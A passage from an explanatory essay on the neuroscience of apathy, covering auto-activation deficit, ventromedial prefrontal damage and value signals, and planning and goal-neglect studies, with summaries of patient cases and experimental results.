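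The same study tested whether stimulation from inside the brain could prompt thought, as a question does. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brainstem stimulates the cortex. The 13 patients and 13 healthy people kept dream diaries at home and then spent two nights in a sleep laboratory. On the second night, the researchers woke them during non-REM sleep and again ten minutes into REM sleep, and asked what they had been dreaming. Four patients (31%) reported something from REM sleep, compared with 12 of the healthy people (92%). Two of those four patients had blank minds during the day.

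The patients' dreams were short and neither bizarre nor emotional. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) reports that one man dreamed of shaving and another patient dreamed of writing, which neither did during the day unless a caregiver prompted them. So at least some of these patients can imagine ordinary actions without outside prompting. This fits the idea that they can still think but rarely start to on their own.

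The result depends on very few people, though, and the nine patients who reported no dream may have dreamed and forgotten, or said little because they say little about anything. Dreaming of shaving also doesn't show that a patient wants to shave. A pure failure to initiate doesn't easily explain the lack of emotion, because the dream imagery had already started and still no feeling came with it.

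### Signs that starting is not the only problem

The police officer ate food he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. Trouble starting an action cannot explain this, because he was already eating. It looks like a change in goal content, in which outcomes he once valued differently now matter equally to him. But Habib reports only how satisfied the officer seemed while eating what he was given. Asking him to choose between a food he used to like and one he used to dislike would have been a better test.

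The professor said, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." He had to force himself to get up in the morning, and he ate on principle, without appetite. So he still started some things without being told to, but doing them didn't appeal to him. He differed from the adynamic patients in Palmisano and colleagues' review, who know what they want to do, and resembled Paul, except that he still had a sense of duty.

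Flat emotion in some patients also suggests that they care less about outcomes. Scientific American describes a retired teacher of 70 who called her nephew's death tragic and said that it would once have devastated her, but that now it was "not such a big deal". She could still judge that an event was bad, and she noticed that her grief was missing. But Habib allows that some patients may feel more than they show, and Laplane's first patient had nearly normal emotional capacities. People with the syndrome probably differ widely in how much they still care about outcomes.

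The professor's memory and concentration were normal, but he failed the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, the patient matches cards by the colour, form or number of the shapes printed on them. The examiner does not reveal which rule applies and says only whether each match is right or wrong. If the rule is colour, most people find it within a few cards. After a run of correct matches, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and the patient has to find the new one. The professor had not found the first rule after 50 cards.

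De Witte and colleagues' patient shows how selective this failure can be. Seven months after her stroke, she scored at the 95th percentile on Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which the person chooses the piece that completes a pattern, but she completed no category in 64 trials of the Wisconsin test. The matrices showed her the possible answers, whereas the Wisconsin test requires people to think of possible rules themselves. Her failure could therefore be another result of poor self-activation, even though someone else had set the task. She could also have had a separate problem with using feedback or giving up a wrong idea, or being told "wrong" may not have bothered her enough to make her try something else.

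### How an action might fail to reach threshold

Levy and Dubois attribute the syndrome to a loss of the amplification that the basal ganglia normally provide. The frontal cortex generates several candidate thoughts and actions at any moment, each a weak signal. The basal ganglia select one that suits the circumstances and boost it past a threshold, and the person then has the thought or performs the action. Without that boost, the frontal cortex still generates candidates, but none reaches the threshold.

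According to this account, the heat on the young woman's skin at the beach would make moving into the shade a candidate action, but the signal was too weak for her to act on. If her mother had told her to move, the instruction would have given the frontal cortex a much stronger signal. Scientific American describes a possible route directly from the brain's language areas to the frontal lobe, which would bypass the damaged amplifier. The action would fade once the outside signal did.

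The account explains why the same patients lack both spontaneous actions and spontaneous thoughts, and why a strong prompt should work better than a weak one. It explains compulsions less well, since counting to a multiple of nine evidently crosses the threshold without a prompt. Perhaps damaged basal ganglia amplify the wrong signal, or fail to switch off one that has got through, but that adds to the original account. The account also doesn't explain why the officer seemed pleased by food he disliked.

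Habib prefers an explanation that starts from emotion. He proposes that regions such as the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex register the value of an object or event to the person, and that the limbic part of the basal ganglia, which handles emotion and reward, translates that value into action. He compares the loops for emotion, thought and movement to three connected gears, with the emotional one driving the others. Damage to the emotional loop would leave movement and reasoning intact but idle. An order from someone else could still set both in motion, but emotional expression would stay flat.

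This account overlaps with the amplification account. In both, a patient may still represent what things are worth but fail to turn that value into action. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2017) interprets Levy and Dubois as saying that the patient processes the emotional side of a situation normally, but the link from a reward to the behaviour that would obtain it is weak. Experiments with hand grips and eye movements have since tested that link directly.

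Levy and Dubois left open whether auto-activation deficit is the loss of a distinct self-activation function or the combination of emotional-affective and cognitive apathy. Signals from the different loops converge on a small area of the globus pallidus, so one small lesion there could weaken both the emotional and the cognitive signals. If the second reading is right, the patient does nothing because few things move him and he cannot organise a plan for those that do, not because he has lost a separate self-activation function.

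### Akinetic mutism, and the comparison with energization

Auto-activation deficit resembles the energization deficit that Stuss found after superior medial frontal damage. Patients with either deficit understand a task and can do it, but have trouble starting or continuing. De Witte and colleagues note that their patient behaved like people with damage to this region.

The two deficits differ in how patients respond to prompts. Stuss's patients were slow even when a letter on a screen signalled exactly when to press a button, whereas prompting is supposed to relieve auto-activation deficit. This difference may be partly due to how the patients were assessed. A doctor who writes that a patient performed correctly on request is unlikely to have noticed a delay of a quarter of a second. Habib cites a series of 25 people with strokes in the caudate nucleus, 15 of whom had abulia, a loss of spontaneous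 activity that the researchers defined as including slow answers to questions. Giving Stuss's reaction-time tasks to patients with pallidal damage would show whether they too are slow when prompted.

The extreme form of such inertia is akinetic mutism, in which a person is awake and seems aware of what is going on but neither moves nor speaks. According to *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*, Hugh Cairns first described it in 1941, in a patient with a cyst in one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. The neurologist Miller Fisher later regarded abulia as a milder form of akinetic mutism.

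In akinetic mutism, even direct commands may get no response. Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues (2014), in *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke*, describe a 48-year-old woman with strokes in the territory of both anterior cerebral arteries, which supply the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes. She could move her eyes normally but could not respond to spoken or visual commands. Yet some patients with akinetic mutism will swat a fly or answer a ringing telephone, according to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the ringing directly activates a well-practised schema, while a doctor's request to raise an arm does not. Whether a prompt works may depend more on how strongly habit links it to a response than on how clear it is.

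Damage to the globus pallidus can also lead to a diagnosis of akinetic mutism. *A Case of Bilateral Globus Pallidus Infarction Onset With Mental Disorder* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a 45-year-old woman who, after strokes on both sides, stopped speaking, no longer did housework of her own accord, and had problems with memory and comprehension. She still ate and washed by herself, so doctors evidently use the term for patients with very different amounts of spontaneous behaviour. Forty days after an operation to widen a neck artery, she could do most of the housework again but still took little initiative with other people.

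Frontal and pallidal damage have similar effects, which suggests but does not prove that the two regions belong to one circuit. Patients with different damage on each side of the brain provide better evidence. Habib describes one who had a stroke in the right caudate nucleus and, several years later, another in the white matter beneath the inner surface of the left frontal lobe. The inertia appeared only after the second stroke. If the caudate and the frontal fibres did unrelated jobs, each would still have been working on one side, whereas if they are stages in one loop, the patient had lost that loop in both hemispheres. Habib cites other patients with athymhormia who had caudate damage on one side and pallidal damage on the other.

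These cases make a single circuit plausible, but the second stroke may have raised the total damage above what the patient could compensate for. A fair comparison would need people with a caudate stroke on one side and a similar-sized stroke in an unrelated region on the other.

Brain scans have not settled whether the loop theory is right. If it is, damage in the basal ganglia or thalamus should reduce activity in the frontal cortex. Laplane and colleagues found relatively low prefrontal metabolism in the seven patients they scanned, and the salesman with thalamic strokes had reduced blood flow in both the caudate nucleus and the medial frontal cortex. But frontal blood flow was normal in the police officer and in De Witte's patient. Low frontal activity could also result from inertia, since someone who is doing and thinking little may use the frontal lobes less.

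Within the frontal lobes, researchers often link this deficit to damage in the anterior cingulate cortex. In people with strokes of the anterior cerebral artery, *Supplementary Motor Complex and Disturbed Motor Control* (2015) found that lesions associated with a lack of self-initiated movement centred on the rear part of this region. So did lesions associated with involuntary grasping and with mirror movements, in which one hand copies the other. This shared location may partly reflect where the artery runs. Surgery provides somewhat more direct evidence. *The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome* (2021) reported that sparing the anterior cingulate during the removal of certain frontal tumours made such inertia less common, although losing the cingulate on one side causes trouble in only some patients.

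Damage to the basal ganglia is an equally unreliable predictor. Bhatia and Marsden's review, *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994), found abulia in 28% of people with caudate lesions and only 10% of those with lesions of the lentiform nucleus, which contains the globus pallidus. The patients in whom neurologists discovered the syndrome are therefore unusual even among people with damage in the same places.

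### When drive and thinking recover separately

Patient LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide, regained much of his drive but not most of his other abilities. His circulation had collapsed after a heroin overdose, and he spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he spoke and acted only when someone stimulated him, and he reported complete mental emptiness and no emotions. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues followed him for three years (*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, 2019). Drug treatment, including levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, did not reduce his inertia.

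Three years after the overdose, LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He reported more thoughts and feelings, and he was dreaming again. On a scale of action and motivation disorders, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive had improved by about 75% since the assessment at 15 months, but his test results had changed much less. He still needed help to plan anything complicated.

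| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning with patterns) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Words produced from a given letter | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| Correct card sorts | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Sorting rules named correctly | 14 | 2 | 3 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled in total, with cues where needed | 46 | 40 | 40 |

His reasoning score was average at 15 months, when he still did very little on his own. His memory depended heavily on prompts, since cues raised his recall from 15 words to 40. It depended on them just as much at 36 months, so whatever let him go shopping unprompted did not help him search his memory without cues. The clearest exception is the letter task, which required him to keep producing words by himself. His score on it tripled as his drive returned, though it was still low. Riveros and colleagues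 treat this as a slight cognitive improvement, but it could equally be part of the recovery of self-activation.

The salesman with thalamic strokes recovered in the opposite way. His memory and abstract reasoning were poor at first and gradually returned to normal over 12 months, but his inertia did not improve at all. The two men are evidence that loss of drive can persist without loss of cognitive ability, and vice versa. Because one problem resolved while the other remained, neither man's inertia can have been just a by-product of his poor thinking, or the reverse. However, these are only two cases, and clinicians publish cases like these because they are unusual.

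Riveros and colleagues explain LD's recovery by the position of his lesions, which were worst in the upper part of the striatum and spared most of the lower part. They propose that upper circuits serve cognition and lower ones motivation, and that his lower circuits were injured but survived. Two earlier patients they cite fit this pattern. One had damage to the lower pallidum and a behavioural disorder, but no executive problems. The other had damage to the upper pallidum and executive problems, but no loss of self-activation. A third patient fits less well, because after damage to the lower pallidum he became sad, hopeless and guilty, which is nearly the opposite of empty and indifferent. LD's damage was also widespread. Blood flow in his frontal lobes was reduced four months after the overdose, and he had no later scan to show whether it had recovered.

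The salesman's case counts against the view that auto-activation deficit is the sum of emotional and cognitive losses, because on that view his inertia should have eased as his thinking recovered. The case of the patient who had a behavioural disorder without executive problems also counts against it. LD's case is compatible with the view, because after his emotional indifference lifted, he still had the trouble planning that cognitive apathy would produce.

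None of these recoveries distinguishes a loss of initiation from a loss of goal content. LD's drive and his emotional responses came back together, and the salesman regained neither. LD's new habit of choosing a film and putting it on requires both having a preference and initiating an action, so we can't tell from it which of the two he had been missing.

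## Emotional-affective apathy: losing the signals that make goals matter

If initiation and goal content are separate, some people should start things readily even though outcomes no longer matter to them in the normal way. We are most likely to find them among patients with damage to the orbital and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Levy and Dubois link to emotional-affective apathy. A healthy person usually feels something when he thinks of what he might do, such as pleasure at the idea of visiting a friend or unease about an unpaid bill. On Levy and Dubois's account, this part of the cortex links such feelings to what the person is doing or about to do. When damage breaks the link, fewer things seem worth doing. The patient forms fewer intentions, and the results of his actions have less effect on what he wants next.

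Several losses could leave someone like Paul indifferent to his roses. He might no longer know which outcomes are good for him, or he might know but not feel drawn to them. Or he might still feel drawn to things, but with preferences that keep changing, so that he would rather garden than watch television but reverses that choice five minutes later. Each possibility needs a different test. Researchers can test knowledge by asking what a sensible person would do, and test whether someone ranks options stably by offering repeated choices between two snacks. To measure how strongly a reward attracts someone, they can see how much faster or harder he works when the reward is larger.

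### How neurons represent value

A value signal is brain activity that represents how good or bad an outcome would be for the individual. Some of the clearest examples come from monkeys. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys worked for food. The monkeys liked raisins best, then apple, then cereal. When the rewards in a block of trials were apple and cereal, some neurons fired strongly after a picture signaled that apple was coming. When the rewards were raisins and apple, the same neurons fired strongly for raisins and only weakly for apple. The apple tasted the same in both blocks, so the neurons were responding to how it compared with the alternative.

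In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad described neurons in the same region whose firing tracked how much a monkey valued a juice, judging by the amounts of other juices it would give up for it. In 2008 they reported that these responses did not depend on which other juice was on offer. This differs from what Tremblay and Schultz found, but the results may be compatible. Tremblay and Schultz kept the same pair of rewards for a whole block, which gave the neurons time to adjust to the range available, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs from trial to trial. Whether value depends on the alternative matters because an animal that values apple equally whatever else is on offer can rank all its options in a single order, but if the value of apple changes with the alternative, the animal's choices may contradict one another.

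Brain scans show that activity in people's ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracks how much they value foods, drinks, money or artworks. According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of lesion studies, this activity also reflects costs such as delay and effort. But recordings and scans cannot show that choice depends on these signals. Valuable things also tend to be exciting and attract attention, so activity that seems to represent value may represent arousal instead. If choice does depend on the signals, people who have lost the region should choose badly, even when the choice is only between two snacks.

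### Patient EVR

The best-known such patient is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount his case in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*. He had behaved responsibly at home and at work until he was 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour left him with damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides. He then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His long marriage ended, a second relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he moved in with his parents. Small decisions could take him hours, and he would drive up and down a street trying to choose a restaurant.

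Despite this, he did normally or better on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, add that he had a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which the inert professor with caudate strokes had failed. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were as good as those of healthy people, so he still knew what was good, at least when asked.

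EVR also differed from Ruth in that nobody had to push him to start a business or a new relationship. He is a candidate for the missing half of the double dissociation between initiation and goal content, but not an ideal one, because he presumably wanted something from the venture that bankrupted him. He seems to have lost the ability to let the importance of an outcome govern his decisions, which is a smaller loss than having no goals.

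A lack of value signals could explain EVR's difficulty choosing a restaurant. If no option ever feels better than the others, a person can keep comparing menus without settling on one. But the same lack must also explain the business and the new partner, where EVR seems to have decided too quickly. An account that allows for both indecision and rashness predicts little about what a particular patient will do. The complexity of the choice may be part of the answer. Vaidya and Fellows (2020) conclude in *Under construction* that the ventromedial and neighbouring regions are important for judging value when options are complex, and choosing a restaurant involves weighing menu, price, distance and atmosphere. In a study of apartment hunting that Schneider and Koenigs cite, patients with ventromedial damage took longer than healthy people and still found fewer suitable apartments.

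Researchers have also tested whether such patients feel less, with conflicting results. Schneider and Koenigs describe early studies in which patients sweated less when shown emotional pictures and reported a sharp drop in negative feelings. In a later study, patients responded normally when researchers tried to change their mood, and their general outlook was more negative than other people's. Patients in one study felt little regret when a gamble they had turned down would have paid more, but patients in another felt normal regret. The damage in the first group extended into the outer part of the orbital cortex, which may explain the difference. Antoine Bechara and Damasio proposed that patients still react to an event when it happens but have lost the feeling that comes with expecting it. That would fit Levy and Dubois's idea of a broken link, because a feeling that comes only after the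 event cannot help someone decide.

### The gambling task

Bechara and colleagues wanted a laboratory test that EVR would fail. They gave each player $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and asked them to win as much as they could. Every card from decks A and B paid $100, and every card from decks C and D paid $50, but some cards also carried an unpredictable penalty. Ten cards from deck A or B brought in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from deck C or D brought in $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. The game ended after 100 cards, though players did not know it would.

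The 44 healthy players and nine people with brain damage elsewhere sampled all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. EVR and six similar patients kept returning to A and B. EVR did no better when he played again a month later, a day after that, and six months later.

After a large penalty, the patients avoided that deck for a while, as healthy players did, but went back to it sooner. Bechara and colleagues also tried a version with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, in which the patients seemed more influenced by the immediate penalties. The patients were therefore neither greedy for reward nor insensitive to punishment. The researchers concluded that the patients' choices were guided by immediate outcomes rather than later ones. They believed the patients had the knowledge they needed but failed to act on it, perhaps because their ideas of future outcomes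 were not marked as positive or negative.

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis holds that the emotional signals marking options as good or bad come from the body. A later experiment by the same group seemed to support it. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for a bad deck, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

Critics have disputed several steps of this argument. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they would not have needed a bodily hunch. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noted that the bad decks pay well at first, so players learn to like them and later have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.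 This suggests that the patients have trouble revising a value they have already learned. They may also have trouble learning values in the first place. In another experiment that Schneider and Koenigs cite, such patients had difficulty learning which of two decks gave the better chance of winning.

The task also requires memory and planning, and damage to the dorsolateral cortex can lower scores too, although a study of 344 people with brain lesions linked poor scores most strongly to ventromedial damage. A more basic weakness of the 1994 experiment is that Bechara and colleagues chose patients who were already known for bad decisions as well as ventromedial damage, so their results cannot show how often such damage leads to bad decisions. Because the game mixes learning, risk, delay and reward, a poor score does not show whether a patient has stopped caring about money, cannot keep track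 of which deck is worth more, or cannot change an old preference.

### Do the patients still have preferences?

Fellows and her colleagues removed most of these complications by asking people which of two things they liked better. The task requires no learning or risk-taking and has no correct answers, but the researchers can check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other.

Suppose a woman chooses an apple over a banana, and a banana over a cherry. She should then choose the apple over the cherry. If she takes the cherry, her choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the three fruits fits them. If she starts with the banana and will pay a penny for each swap she prefers, a trader can sell her the apple, then the cherry, then the banana again, leaving her with the same fruit and three pennies fewer. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive.

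Fellows and Farah tried this in 2007 with ten ventromedial patients, who chose between famous people, foods and colours. The patients contradicted themselves more often than healthy people or people with other frontal damage. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows repeated the test in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed* (2012), with 15 ventromedial patients, eight patients with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. Participants went through five categories of 12 items each (fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies) and chose between every pair within a category, making 330 choices in total. The researchers ranked the items in each category by how often the person chose them, and counted an error whenever the person chose a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one.

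The ventromedial patients made the most errors, averaging about 29 each, or 9% of their choices, although their difference from the other frontal patients only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. The three groups did not differ significantly when they had to pick the older of two men, the longer of two lines or the purer of two blues, so the ventromedial patients could compare things and press the right part of the screen.

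The patients' decision times also gave little sign that everything had become equally dull to them. Most people decide quickly between things they value very differently and slowly between things they value about equally. If the patients had found everything equally dull, this pattern should have flattened, or their choices should have become slower or faster overall, but neither happened consistently. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues concluded that the patients give each option a distinct value at any moment, but that this value drifts from one trial to the next. The decision times also mean that EVR's hours of indecision are not typical of people with such damage, at least for simple choices such as one between two puppies.

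*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used real choices between different amounts of two snack foods. Patients with ventromedial damage were more likely to break a rule from economics that tests whether any consistent set of values could have produced a person's choices. Seven of the 15 patients in the 2012 study had also taken part in this one, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

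However, counting cycles doesn't show why a person produces them. She may have no coherent ranking, and firmly prefer C to A even though her other choices imply the opposite. Or she may have a coherent but unstable ranking, and like A best on most days but sometimes change her mind. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated these possibilities by presenting each pair 15 times. Their participants chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, which the researchers had selected to be close in value.

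The test uses the proportion of times a person chooses one item over another. If each choice comes from some complete ranking, even one that changes from trial to trial, then for any three items

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Someone who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 and fails. Someone who chooses the earlier letter in each pair 70% of the time scores 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7 and passes, even though her choices will often form a cycle by chance. With five items, only 5% of all possible sets of proportions pass for every trio.

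| Group | People | Choices that formed cycles | Significant failures of the test | Variability of the decision process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 9.9% | 0 of 39 | 0.12 |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% | 1 of 30 | 0.07 |
| Healthy | 20 | 5.7% | 5 of 60 | 0.09 |

None of the ventromedial patients failed in any category, though some healthy people did. The last column comes from a model in which a preference builds up noisily until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. Higher numbers mean more noise. The ventromedial patients had significantly more noise than either other group but did not differ from them in any other part of the model. Yu and colleagues concluded that the region keeps preferences steady and that people can have coherent preferences without it, presumably because other parts of the brain also assess value.

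Passing the test doesn't prove that someone cares about the options. If Paul pressed the buttons at random, he would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 for every trio and pass. The individual results are better evidence that most of these patients were not guessing. One patient produced an unusually large number of cycles but still turned down the same artwork in 59 of 60 trials. Another patient's choices among the artworks were much closer to guessing. This patient chose the most popular picture over each of the others only 53% to 67% of the time, and even with random choices, the most popular of five pictures will be chosen in slightly more than half of its trials.

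The differences between groups are also modest. The patients made more cycles than healthy people, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05, one-tailed), and patients with other frontal damage made nearly as many. *Economic and social values in the brain* describes such effects as small and not always present, in patients who can still make decisions readily. Most people with the lesion that was expected to remove value signals can still report likes and dislikes in a couple of seconds, so they are poor examples of people without goals. But these experiments require a choice on every trial, and someone can consistently prefer chocolate to liquorice without ever getting up to fetch either.

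### Liking something less and choosing it anyway

Ranking two things on request is different from letting their current value guide an action. *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making* (Reber and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a method from animal research. A person learns which actions produce which foods, then eats one of the foods until he has had enough of it. He will then choose that food less often if he is acting for the sake of the outcome, but just as often as before if he is acting from habit.

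Patients with ventromedial damage learned the actions normally, and after eating their fill they gave the food the ratings a healthy person would, but they kept choosing it. Among experiments on these patients, this one comes closest to Levy and Dubois's claim, because the patients' feeling about the food changed and their behaviour did not. It fits poorly with a theory of apathy, though, because the patients were too persistent in pursuing a reward. It also complicates the idea of goal content, because a patient who keeps working for a food he no longer enjoys is still disposed to pursue it, even though it matters less to him than it did.

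Schneider and Koenigs also describe a 2011 experiment by Camille, Tsuchida and Fellows, which suggests that the ventromedial region deals more with the value of things than with the value of actions. Patients with damage there had trouble learning which deck of cards led to reward, but not which of two hand movements did. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the superior medial region that Stuss linked to energization, showed the opposite pattern. This is a better double dissociation than the contrast between slow and careless patients in the task-switching study. But both tasks tested learning from reward, so the experiment separates two kinds of valuation and leaves open whether valuation is separate from initiation.

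### How strongly a reward attracts

Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, used eye movements to measure how much a larger reward speeds people up, which none of these experiments did. They searched the records of 453 people who had bled around the brain and found 19 they could test whose damage was confined to the ventral and medial frontal region. On each trial, these patients and 32 healthy people heard a voice announce a maximum reward of 0, 10 or 50 pence. Two discs then lit up one after the other, and participants had to look at the second as fast as possible without glancing at the first, which was a distractor. The faster they looked at the second disc, the more of the reward they won.

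The voice had just announced the reward, so participants didn't have to work out what was valuable. The experiment therefore measured incentive motivation, the process that turns an expected reward into effort or speed. In healthy people, the prospect of 50 pence raised the top speed of the eyes from 458 to 489 degrees per second. In the patients, top speed rose from 443 to 459, about half as much. Pupils also widen when people expect a reward, and people can hardly widen them on purpose. The patients' pupils widened less and later than those of healthy people. Money still helped the patients ignore the distracting disc about as much as it helped healthy people.

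On average, then, the patients knew what was on offer but responded to it more weakly, as expected in emotional-affective apathy. Thirteen of the 19 also met the criteria for apathy on a standard rating scale, five of them severely. But the severity of patients' apathy was not significantly correlated with how weakly they responded to money. With 19 people, a correlation has to be about 0.46 to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Still, it provides no direct evidence that a weaker response to reward made these patients apathetic.

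Individual results also varied widely around the average. In a few patients, money increased eye speed more than it did in healthy people, and one was more than three standard deviations above the healthy average. These patients tended to have damage in the part of the ventromedial cortex where brain scans find value signals. Patients with damage there were also less apathetic than patients whose damage lay elsewhere in the medial frontal lobe. If the region simply produced the signals that make rewards attractive, damage to it should have weakened the effect of money and made patients more apathetic.

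Manohar and Husain suggest that the basal ganglia calculate what a reward is worth and use this to drive behaviour, while the ventromedial cortex adjusts the effect to the circumstances. Damage could then either weaken or disinhibit the response to reward, depending on its exact location. Nineteen patients are too few to establish with confidence which locations produce which effect.

A later experiment suggests that the region adjusts values as well as supplying them. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, asked 18 people with medial prefrontal damage (on both sides in only one of them) to choose which of two options was more likely to win and then bet on their choice. In healthy people, the previous bet and the rejected option influenced the new bet. The patients showed less of this bias and bet more rationally. Perhaps the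 healthy brain values an option partly by comparing it with the alternatives, as the neurons in Tremblay and Schultz's study did, and the damage had reduced this comparison.

### Where the account has gaps

Levy and Dubois place the emotional part of the basal ganglia, the ventral striatum, in the same loop as the orbital and ventromedial cortex, so damage to either should cause the same apathy. Damage confined to the ventral striatum has not clearly produced apathy. Such damage is rare, so the lack of cases does not refute the theory, but it leaves half of the proposed loop without direct evidence. Manohar and Husain found tentative evidence of the expected effect, with damage near the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum, associated with a weaker response to money. The association was not significant after their standard correction for testing many brain locations, but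 it was when they treated the two sides of the brain as one.

Frontal damage in this area can also cause disinhibition, which looks like the opposite of apathy. In the 1970s Dietrich Blumer and Frank Benson described patients who became apathetic, irritable and disinhibited after damage to the lower frontal lobes. Berlin, Rolls and Kischka (2004) link orbitofrontal damage to disinhibited and socially inappropriate behaviour, and to trouble giving up a choice that no longer brings a reward. Losing the emotional signals attached to outcomes could explain both apathy and disinhibition, because a person may do little if good outcomes don't attract him and act rashly if bad ones don't worry him. But to predict which a patient will show, the theory needs to specify what else drives his behaviour. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues suggest that unstable values might contribute to apathy, because things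 a person used to value would less often prompt him to act. They did not measure apathy, so we don't know whether their most inconsistent patients were also the least active.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from frontotemporal dementia, a degenerative disease that often begins in the frontal lobes and causes severe apathy. It is far more common than a lesion confined to the ventromedial cortex, but it spreads to other regions. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, a study of risky choices, notes that the disease also shrinks the ventral striatum, which could by itself reduce the anticipation of reward. When a patient with this disease scores as emotionally apathetic on a questionnaire, the cause could be the loss of orbital and ventromedial cortex, the loss of striatum, or both.

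## Cognitive apathy: losing the plan or failing to act on a known goal

Levy and Dubois propose cognitive inertia as the mechanism of cognitive apathy, the form of apathy they link to damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and upper caudate. For example, a man with cognitive inertia may intend to phone his daughter on her birthday, look forward to the call and be able to dial, but still not call her. He may never work out that he must first find her new number, or he may work it out at lunch and forget it by six.

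Cognitive inertia covers failures to plan, to keep later steps in mind while doing the first (working memory), to switch between activities, and to work out an unstated rule, as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires. The abilities involved overlap with Stuss's task setting and monitoring. A person who can't plan or work out rules may never form an intention definite enough to act on. If working memory or switching fails, the person is more likely to start a task and leave it unfinished.

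### A puzzle with a hidden step

Tim Shallice designed the Tower of London to test planning. The person sees coloured beads on three pegs and has to move them, one at a time, until they match a target picture. Suppose a red bead sits on top of a blue one on the left peg, and a green bead sits on the middle peg. The target is the same except that blue sits on top of red. The shortest solution takes four moves: red to the right peg, blue onto green, red back to the left peg, and blue on top of red.

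The puzzle is awkward because the red and blue beads start on the left peg and have to finish there in the opposite order. The person has to empty that peg before he can rebuild the pile, but the picture doesn't show this subgoal, so he must think of it himself. If he doesn't, he may not move at all, because no single move makes the beads look more like the picture. If he thinks of it but loses it after the first move, he sees a red bead on a peg that is empty in the picture. The obvious correction is to put it back, which returns him to the start. He can repeat this indefinitely or give up.

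Someone who gives up at this point may look uninterested. Telling him to carry on should not help much, but telling him to put the blue bead on the green one should. A patient with auto-activation deficit should need only to be told to carry on. An examiner can't tell from a low score alone which problem a patient has, and patients can also fail for other reasons. *Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* notes that some studies have found the puzzle also requires good visuospatial skills.

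### Knowing the rule and ignoring it

In the Tower of London task, people have to work out the missing subgoal themselves. Some patients with frontal damage fail to act even on a goal that someone has just given them, though they can repeat it. In *The central executive component of working memory*, Baddeley and Duncan recall that the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it. Another patient, whom Baddeley had described earlier, was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He began cutting at once and continued while acknowledging that he was not supposed to.

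In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) named the phenomenon goal neglect and defined it as disregarding a task requirement that the person has understood and remembered. Clinicians had seen it only occasionally, so they needed a task that would produce it reliably.

In the task, pairs of letters or digits flash up side by side on a screen, two and a half pairs per second. An instruction at the start of each trial tells the person which side to watch, and he repeats aloud any letters that appear there. After the tenth of the 13 pairs, a plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second. A plus means he should watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus means the left. On half the trials, he must change sides to follow the sign.

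In the main experiment, 90 adults aged 29 to 47 did the task. Before scoring began, the experimenter made sure each could explain what both signs meant. A sheet of paper marked PLUS on the right and another marked MINUS on the left stayed on the table as a reminder. Even so, 15 people ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started. When the experimenter asked for the rule again at the end of the block, all 15 gave it correctly.

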